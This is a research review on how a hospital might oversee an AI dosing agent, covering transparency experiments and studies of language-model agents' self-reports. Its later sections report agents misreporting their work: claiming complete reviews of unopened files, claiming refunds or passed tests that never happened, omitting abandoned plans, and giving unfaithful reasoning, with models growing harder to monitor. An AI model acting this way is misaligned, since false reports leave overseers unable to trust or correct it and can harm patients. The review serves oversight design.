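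Laziness may be only part of the explanation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. A chess program may recommend a sacrifice that wins with perfect play but loses if the player misses the right follow-up three moves later. A slightly worse move that the player understands could give a better result. If so, an adviser should consider what its user can do next, which an agent that plays the whole game itself doesn't need to do.

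A single dose of antibiotic is often a self-contained decision, which favours version (b). Treating an infection over two weeks is more like a chess game, because each decision affects later ones. A doctor who accepts an unfamiliar drug on an agent's recommendation also has to manage its side effects, possibly at night when nobody is consulting the agent. A hospital could therefore flag the decisions that lead to others when staff are experienced, and give recommendations when staff are newer or time is short.

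The chess experiment used very reliable signals. A less reliable agent's flags can't mislead people as directly as its recommendations can, but people can still miss something important when the agent fails to flag it. The experiment also didn't compare advised players with a program playing alone. A modern chess program would beat all of them, so attention signals make sense only where the organisation needs the person to decide, or expects the person to have to continue without the AI.

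### What would settle it for the hospital

The hospital first needs to know how accurate the agent and the pharmacists are separately. As in the off-switch example, the more accurate the agent is, the fewer of its correct doses the pharmacists can change before their changes do more harm than good.

How much pharmacists can add also depends on whether they and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 95 doses in 100 right and the pharmacists get 90. If they are never wrong about the same patient, a pharmacist who always knew which to believe would get all 100 doses right. If all five of the agent's mistakes are also among the pharmacists' ten, comparing their answers cannot raise the total above 95. Pharmacists therefore add most when they use information that the agent lacks, such as the dialysis, and least when they reread the same chart. The hospital can measure the overlap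 by having both work out doses separately for the same patients, then counting the cases in which only one was wrong.

The harm from an unnoticed failure could still reverse the answer. Suppose a software update makes the agent use an old dosing table, and every order it touches is wrong until someone notices. If the pharmacist has the same chance q of noticing at each wrong order, it takes 1/q wrong orders on average to notice the problem. Under (b), q might be 0.25, so the pharmacist would on average notice at the fourth wrong order and stop it, after three had gone through. Under (e), where pharmacists only read reports, q might be 0.05, so an average of 20 wrong orders would have taken effect by the time the pharmacist noticed. Each failure would then cause an average of 17 more wrong doses under (e) than under (b).

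Suppose also that the hospital handles 50,000 orders a year and has one such failure, and that in normal running advised pharmacists spoil one more dose in every 1,000 than they correct. Letting the agent act would then avoid 50 errors a year and add 17. It would be the better choice unless each wrong dose from the failure did about three times as much harm as an ordinary error, or such failures happened about three times a year. If q under (e) were 0.01 instead, one failure would let 100 wrong changes through, and advice would be better even though the agent was just as accurate in normal running. The hospital could raise q under either version by using ordinary software to compare each day's doses with the current table.

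## Does showing an agent's reasons help operators judge its advice?

Whether the pharmacist notices a wrong dose also depends on what the screen shows about how the agent chose it. The case for advisory agents depends on the screen showing enough to judge the advice. Researchers have tested the effect of showing more of an agent's reasons, mostly with simulated military vehicles. People who see the reasons usually make better use of the agent's good advice. They also catch more of its bad advice in some experiments but not in others, and catching bad advice matters more for a hospital.

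### Three levels of transparency

The model behind many of these experiments comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built it on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The model lists what an agent's display should show to support each of these. For version (b) of the hospital agent, the display might look like this:

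| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, current state and proposed action | Goal: keep the antibiotic at a safe and effective level. Proposal: halve tonight's dose. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Kidney function has fallen since Monday. The dosing table gives half the usual dose. Records used: laboratory results and medication chart. |
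| 3 | The predicted outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty | Drug level tomorrow morning: 85 percent likely to be in the target range. Main uncertainty: only one kidney test since Monday. |

A pharmacist who knows that the patient is on dialysis has nothing to check at level 1. At level 2, the pharmacist can tell from the list of records that the agent hasn't seen the dialysis schedule. Level 3 adds a prediction that the pharmacist can recognise as doubtful because of the dialysis.

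Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough, and each addition gives the operator more to read. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust, since an operator should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable.

### How experiments score an operator

To score operators, Chen and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Each decision has one of four results:

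| | The agent is right | The agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts | hit | false alarm |
| The operator refuses | miss | correct rejection |

They add a fifth result for an operator who rejects wrong advice but then makes a different mistake, like a pharmacist who rejects a dose as too high and orders one that is too low. Many experiments rule out this result by offering only two options.

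Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. Bias measures how readily the operator agrees, whatever the advice:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative bias means the operator leans towards agreeing.

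Suppose the hospital's agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without reasons, the pharmacist accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. With reasons, the pharmacist accepts 69 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 84 and d′ rises from about 1.10 to 1.66, but the pharmacist accepts ten wrong doses in both cases.

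The rise in d′ is still a real improvement, as two hypothetical cases show:

| | Hits (of 75) | Correct rejections (of 25) | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 60 | 15 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| With reasons | 69 | 15 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| More willing to agree, but no better at telling right from wrong | 69 | about 9 | 1.10 | −0.86 |
| Better at telling right from wrong, but no more willing to agree | about 65 | about 18 | 1.66 | −0.29 |

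If the pharmacist had only become more willing to agree, the extra hits would have come with about six more wrong doses accepted. Showing the reasons prevented that. The pharmacist could instead have used the same improvement to catch about three more wrong doses, while refusing about four more right ones. If a wrong dose does much more harm than an unnecessary refusal, the hospital would prefer that result, even with slightly fewer correct decisions in total.

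### More agreement, but not always more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports nearly the same pattern as the invented example. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. Rain and other conditions could change each vehicle's scores on these criteria. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how much weight the program gave to each criterion. For the other half, they also saw charts of the scores it had calculated, which showed the conditions it had allowed for.

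| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The students also found the work slightly less demanding with the fuller display. Overall, they chose correctly in roughly 87 percent of missions with the fuller display and 83 percent with the sparser one. In 20 earlier practice missions without advice, they chose correctly about 83 percent of the time. The advice therefore seems to have helped them only when they could see the reasons for it, though they had little experience when they did the practice missions.

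The fuller display made the Recommender's errors visible. For instance, if the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not study such displays closely enough to check the advice.

An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that people check an agent's advice when they expect it to be unreliable. Before each block of missions, the researchers told participants how reliable the advice would be. A more transparent display helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. A hospital would probably not buy an agent it expected to be wrong often, so a transparent display may not help its staff reject wrong advice.

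In another experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency made people's judgement worse. Participants showed more automation bias, rejected less of the wrong advice and had lower sensitivity. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review that lists this experiment in its references, concludes that no study found a decline in decision accuracy. Both can be right, because when an agent is usually right, people who agree with it more often can make more correct decisions even if they are getting worse at spotting its mistakes. For example, if the pharmacist's hits rose from 60 to 69 but correct rejections fell from 15 to 8, correct decisions would rise from 75 to 77 while d′ fell from 1.10 to 0.94.

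Hussein and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simulated swarm of drones, as Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) report in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*. People correctly rejected more of the agent's recommendations when their trust came from transparency, and rejected fewer recommendations overall when it came from the agent's reliability.

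### How the operator's task changes the result

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments and sorts them by the operator's task. In six of them, operators responded to proposals, as the pharmacist does in versions (b) and (c). Transparency generally helped them accept right proposals and reject wrong ones without adding to their workload, although it made some slower and others faster. In five experiments, operators supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary, which is closer to version (d), and the results were moderately positive. In the other six, people only monitored the agent, and the reviewers found no clear pattern. Version (e) is closest to this, though the pharmacist can still correct a change afterwards.

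Skraaning and Jamieson, who also ran the control-room experiment on degrees of automation, tested several forms of transparency with licensed nuclear operators supervising automation. Showing what the automation was doing next to each component of the plant helped operators detect and respond to problems. The researchers then tested an agent that started up the whole plant, and gave some operators separate screens showing its activities. Those operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks than operators without the screens. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. A pharmacist who has to read an agent's trace in one window and the patient's chart in another could have the same difficulty.

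The evidence from the 17 experiments is limited. Twelve used people who weren't experts in the task, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. The reviewers didn't calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too differently. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, written by the model's developers, is more positive and describes consistent improvements across their own experiments.

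A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency improved accuracy and speed, and also made people depend more on the automation. The size of the accuracy gain is unclear from the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), which describes it as large in one place and small to medium in another.

### Why confidence figures did little

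Level 3 of the model includes uncertainty, and the simplest way to display it is to say how confident the agent is. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half their students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" (the advice was right 90 percent of the time) or "somewhat confident" (60 percent). The labels were accurate and the students used them, but overall the labels made no difference to accuracy, speed or trust.

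This is because two effects cancelled out. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice (74 percent, compared with 64 percent when it was highly confident), but they also rejected more of its correct advice. The labels changed how readily students agreed without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The labels also made confident errors harder to catch, which is a problem if an agent is confident because it lacks information, such as that the patient is on dialysis.

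When an operator must choose between two options, advice that is 60 percent likely to be right is still better than the alternative, unless the operator knows something more. A low-confidence label on such advice can help only by prompting a closer look. If low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong, the label can also be a reason to reject it. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter with pilots facing ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less prone to automation bias, and some rejected all low-confidence advice. This worked well in the experiment, but few hospitals would keep an agent whose low-confidence advice was usually wrong.

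Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence figures. They asked 56 students to steer a ship away from a collision with advice from a program called Caskade. Half saw the program's confidence, as a percentage, beside each recommendation. The percentages had no significant effect on how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the program. But the percentages weren't very informative. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but displayed 75 to 80 percent. On the hardest, it was right 59 percent of the time and displayed 65 to 69 percent. This experiment is weaker evidence against confidence figures than the one with the Recommender, whose labels were accurate.

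### Explaining the agent beforehand

Before using an agent, an operator can also learn what it takes into account. In another experiment with Caskade, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the program considered the traffic rules for ships as well as safety and efficiency. The rules favoured turning right, but Caskade sometimes advised turning left because the other considerations outweighed them. Students followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in an earlier experiment with a version of Caskade that ignored the rules.

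This doesn't show that the explanation helped, because both the program and the instructions had changed. Students followed 72 percent of the correct advice to turn and 68 percent of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Pharmer and colleagues claim better performance in their abstract, but they conclude in their general discussion that ships passed each other no more safely than in the earlier experiment.

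Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested giving people the facts of the situation before the AI's advice. In two online experiments with 90 people each, participants approved or aborted simulated landings on Mars. Some first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry, while others saw the proposed flight path without this background. Everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's. People who had seen the background made better decisions both before and after seeing the AI's, and were better at recognising its errors.

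They had more information than the others, so it isn't surprising that they did better. But a hospital could use the method without knowing how the agent reached its answer. A hospital that has pharmacists write down their own dose first could show them the kidney results and the day's appointments at that point. Since this lengthens each review, the hospital might reserve it for risky drugs.

### RoboLeader: when more detail made things worse

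*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether showing an agent's reasons prevents complacency, measured by how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The agent, RoboLeader, commands several robots for one person. Sixty participants each supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a robot ground vehicle. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from a commander. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong.

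One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. For the last group, the message added how many hours ago the report of the danger had arrived. Everyone also received messages from the commander, which contained what they needed to judge the suggestions. The average results were:

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
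| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When RoboLeader gave a short reason, people accepted almost two thirds fewer wrong suggestions and did not reject significantly more right ones. With the Recommender, by contrast, reasons helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. This may be because RoboLeader's reasons were easier to check. RoboLeader named one danger, and the commander's messages made clear whether it was still present, while students using the Recommender had to compare several calculated scores with the symbols on a map.

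Showing the age of the report alongside the agent's reason undid most of the benefit of showing the reason. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, since participants had no rule for deciding whether a report was too old, and so they deferred to the agent. In a related paper, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, they analysed eye movements and concluded that people given the most detail were probably overwhelmed rather than complacent. That fits poorly with the participants' own ratings, since this group reported less time pressure and frustration than the group given only the reason.

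Trust was lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. It was significantly lower than in the group shown the most detail, but the difference from the group shown no reasons was small enough to be chance. A hospital that asked pharmacists which display they trusted most could therefore choose one with which they accept more wrong suggestions.

In a second experiment, people could see dangers on the alternative route as well, and RoboLeader's reasons covered all of these dangers and how it had weighed them. The reasons had little effect on complacency. Ambiguous detail again appeared to make people less accurate and quicker to decide, and differences between individuals mattered more. Short reasons may therefore prevent complacency mainly when operators have little other information, so a pharmacist with the full chart open, for example, might gain less from them.

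The experiments suggest that an agent should explain what a detail means for the decision. If an agent tells a pharmacist only that a kidney test was taken 20 hours ago, the pharmacist has to guess whether this matters. The agent could add that hospital rules require a new test after 12 hours. The experiments don't show that more detail is always harmful, since the age of a report is only one kind of detail and the Recommender's much fuller charts did some good.

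### What carries over to language-model agents

The Recommender, Caskade and RoboLeader were simple programs. The researchers planned the programs' mistakes and designed displays that accurately described what the programs had done. If the Recommender did not account for rain, its chart left out the rain, so a careful student could find the error. A language-model agent writes much of its own trace, and the reasons it gives may be unfaithful. At best, these experiments show how much operators gain from faithful explanations.

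The percentages may not apply to hospitals either. The Recommender and RoboLeader were wrong a quarter to a third of the time, and the students learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. A good hospital agent might be wrong once or twice in a hundred cases, and the pharmacist might never find out. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment suggests that people check an agent least when they expect it to be reliable. But pharmacists know far more about drugs than students know about unmanned vehicles, and Tatasciore and colleagues point out that studies with experts in realistic tasks have generally found that transparency improves performance.

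People's responses to the displays are more likely to carry over. A pharmacist under time pressure has no obvious reason to read several pages of trace more carefully than students read a few bar charts. Reasons will probably still be most useful when they are short and the pharmacist can compare them with something the agent didn't supply. The scoring method also works for any agent. The hospital could use it with planted errors to test whether a new display helps pharmacists catch mistakes or only makes them agree faster.

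A hospital can also make part of the display accurate by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, record which charts the agent opened, which dosing table it consulted and which order it prepared. This log provides the proposed action at level 1 and the list of records at level 2. It is enough to show that the agent never looked at the dialysis schedule, but not why it chose the dose.

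## Can operators rely on what a language-model agent says about its own work?

Ordinary software can log what the hospital's agent opened and changed, but the agent itself writes the plan, the reasons and the closing summary. This text can be accurate but so long that the pharmacist misses the agent's mistakes, or it can be easy to follow but untrue. A better display should help the pharmacist find mistakes in a long account, but it may also make an untrue one more convincing.

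### Finding errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The agent's trace lists the plan, each action with a reason, screenshots and summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about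 what the agent was doing but decided not to check. In the failed pizza attempt, the person read the trace and believed it when it listed three added items, although the cart held two.

The second study compared three shorter summaries. People returned to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right, with the full trace still available.

| Summary | What it shows | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when it was right | Average time |
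|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But people's comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A process like "Read the kidney result, look up the dosing table, calculate the dose" looks reasonable even if the agent read the wrong row of the table.

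The specification's list of assumptions would be especially useful in the hospital, where a line such as "Assumes the patient is not on dialysis" would alert the pharmacist immediately. But the researchers wrote these summaries by hand. To list an assumption itself, an agent would first have to recognise that it was making one.

The new display in the third study linked a specification to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

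| | Standard trace | New display | Effect (Hedges' g, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People gave two more correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display than with the standard trace. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the standard trace. With the new display, people were also more confident about the errors they missed.

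This may be partly because the display relied on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers put a green tick beside it. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

Most of these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is based on only 11 missed errors with each display, some of them missed by the same people. Studies of this size are good for finding out how people miss errors, but they can't establish how often operators elsewhere would miss them.

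*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a "silent" defect that the task's checks missed, and in two it had a visible defect that they caught. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

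People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily dealt with the visible defects, but this was hardly a test of vigilance, because the failed checks came with a comment pointing out the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

Most people who missed a silent defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 tasks, people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they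 didn't realise what it meant.

The 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent. Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. In a hospital, a pharmacist who knows the drug might therefore check an agent's work better than one who knows the software.

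A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, planting an occasional error would measure how well pharmacists check but wouldn't keep them alert for long.

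### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

The pizza order shows that reading a trace carefully doesn't help if the trace is false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport what they did. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of the agent's tool calls. The test was lenient, because they counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

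In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The final report was therefore misleading in about 55 percent of all runs. Every model produced misleading reports, in 59 to 96 percent of its incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

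Nothing in the set-up pushed the agents to mislead. The tools worked, the files fitted within each model's working memory, and the agents were instructed to report how they had scoped their review. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the weakness isn't limited to old systems, although newer versions may do better. An agent that checks one dose might also skip less than one that reviews a whole folder. But "I reviewed the full chart" is the kind of claim these agents got wrong, and it would reassure a pharmacist wondering about dialysis.

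Agents can also report results they never achieved. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database afterwards in 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. In one example, the agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Agents failed 1,730 tasks. They claimed success in 45 percent of the airline failures and 47 percent of the retail failures. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims made up about 6 percent of all conversations.

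In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away, agents claimed success in only 3 percent of failures. Advani thinks this check may explain the low rate but notes that confirming it would take more such settings.

A false report can also lead to further errors. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button while booking a trip. It reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared, then made real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen.

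### Plans that the agent abandons

Even a sincere plan can mislead a reader who assumes that the agent followed it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and final report across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. Agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average.

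Departing from the plan isn't necessarily a fault. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. An agent that finds an outdated kidney test should change course, and the pharmacist only needs to know that it did.

The agents' final reports contained little information about what the agents had done. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Some omissions are expected, because a report has to be shorter than the log, and a typical session had 59 actions and four claims about them. But the reports were also a poor guide to the types of action taken. When the researchers gave another model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports were about equally uninformative whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

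Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift back towards an abandoned plan. They used two measures:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps carried out in order ÷ all planned steps)

repair = (share of the report that matches the plan) − (share of the report that matches the log)

Suppose the hospital's agent plans to read the chart, calculate a dose, prepare an order and check for drug interactions. It reads the chart and prepares an order but skips the other two, so divergence is 0.5. If its report lists all four steps, the whole report matches the plan and half of it matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the report lists only the two steps the agent took, repair is 0.

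Across all sessions the median repair was zero, so reports didn't usually match the plan more closely than the log. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and repair can't be above zero. This makes the correlation weaker evidence of drift than it appears. It also concerns only the order and type of steps, so it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about results.

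Some of the agent's claims about its work were plainly wrong. In one session it reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. The researchers tried to measure how common such claims were by having a language model compare the agent's claims with the logs. The model judged 35 percent of the claims unsupported, but its judgements agreed poorly with a human coder's and were biased in the agent's favour, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the figure.

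### Reasons that didn't produce the choice

An agent can open every record it claims to have opened, follow its plan to the end and still give an unfaithful explanation. For example, it might say it chose a dose because of the patient's kidney result when it chose that dose because it is common on the ward. The log of its actions would look the same whichever reason was true.

Researchers have mostly studied this by putting a hint to some answer in a question and checking whether the model switches to that answer. If it does but its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the choice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mentioned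 their use of a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A hard calculation, for example, is difficult to do without written steps, so those steps have to contain much of the calculation. But the paper also cites a finding that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and might not keep working.

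If faithfulness depends on the model needing its written reasoning, its reasons for routine doses may be the least closely tied to its choices, because looking up a routine dose in a table is easy for a current model. The hospital's pharmacist may also see very little of the reasoning. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5 percent of the records contained any of the model's thinking, usually in short fragments that looked like summaries.

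Newer models seem to need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when told to. Neither measures faithfulness directly, but together they led OpenAI to expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

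The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, came to a similar view in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people or software catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some have weakened faster than they expected. One of these is models' need to write out their working, since recent models can solve harder mathematics problems without doing so. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, but AISI gave no data on how often this happens in ordinary use, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

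This is a trend in what models can do, and a hospital can't use it to calculate the chance that a particular reason is false. Even direct measurements of faithfulness would be hard to transfer to other settings, because faithfulness depends on the situation. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates that it can change with how a cue reaches the model.

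An unfaithful explanation may not look suspicious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models silently departed from an instruction to be faithful to their task. GPT-4o's reasoning was mostly about the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning contained responsible-looking thoughts about safety, and a reader would have needed the original instruction to see that these thoughts had replaced the task. Reassuringly, when a model explicitly reasoned towards following the instruction, it almost always followed it.

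Agents can also state how confident they are, but this too may be misleading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two qualities that stated confidence needs. It should be well calibrated, and it should discriminate, meaning that it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. An agent that gets 90 percent of doses right and reports 90 percent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the pharmacist decide which doses to check. After testing 15 models, the researchers named predictability, which covers both qualities, as one of the two areas most in need of work.

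### Checking the account against something else

Operators can use a log of tool calls, which the agent doesn't write, to catch a false claim of a full review. But if the log lists only which records the agent opened, they can't tell from it that the agent saw, for example, just the first line of a dialysis schedule and missed a patient's appointment.

A matching action is not enough to support a claim about a result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the display should mark any claimed result that the agent took no action to verify. If the agent reports that a dose is within the safe range but never ran the range check, the pharmacist would see a warning beside the claim.

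For many claims, the simplest check is to look at the system that the agent was supposed to change. The pharmacy's software can show whether the new order exists, and for which patient and dose. Advani found that having a second AI model read the trace instead worked badly. Five models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best result was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the models, much as reasonable-looking steps misled Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants. A simple program trained on the wording of past conversations scored 0.83. Operators can use such a program to choose which cases to look at, but they still need to check the database to confirm what happened.

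Checks on the state of a system can also make problems easier for users to find. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) first gave six people recordings of web tasks that an agent had failed, and each person took about 15 minutes to find the problems in three of them. The researchers then built a system that describes what the web page should look like before or after each important step, so that users can check a few key states instead of replaying every action. With these checks and instructions for recovering from errors, the agent's success rate rose from 24.2 to 70.1 percent across 15 tasks. In a study with nine users, the checks helped people notice and understand the agent's problems. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the agent carries out many of the checks itself and can get them wrong.

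Tests can check whether the work is right without relying on the agent's account, but a test covers only what its author thought of, as the silent defects showed. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to write the tests for its own code, which can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. Similarly, software that compares the agent's doses with the current table would miss the dialysis unless its rules included dialysis.

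A hospital can partly test an agent's stated reason by changing one fact in a copy of the case and running the agent again. Each version needs several runs because an agent can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the agent recommends the lower dose in 19 of 20 runs with the patient on one ward and in 9 of 20 with the patient on another. The ward then affects the choice, even if every explanation the agent gives is about kidneys. But this method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test, and it shows that a fact matters without showing how the agent used it.

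Interpretability research tries to examine a model's internal process directly. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers train it on examples where they know the answer, such as whether the model used a planted hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested such probes in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use the hint, and did so as well as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning afterwards. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

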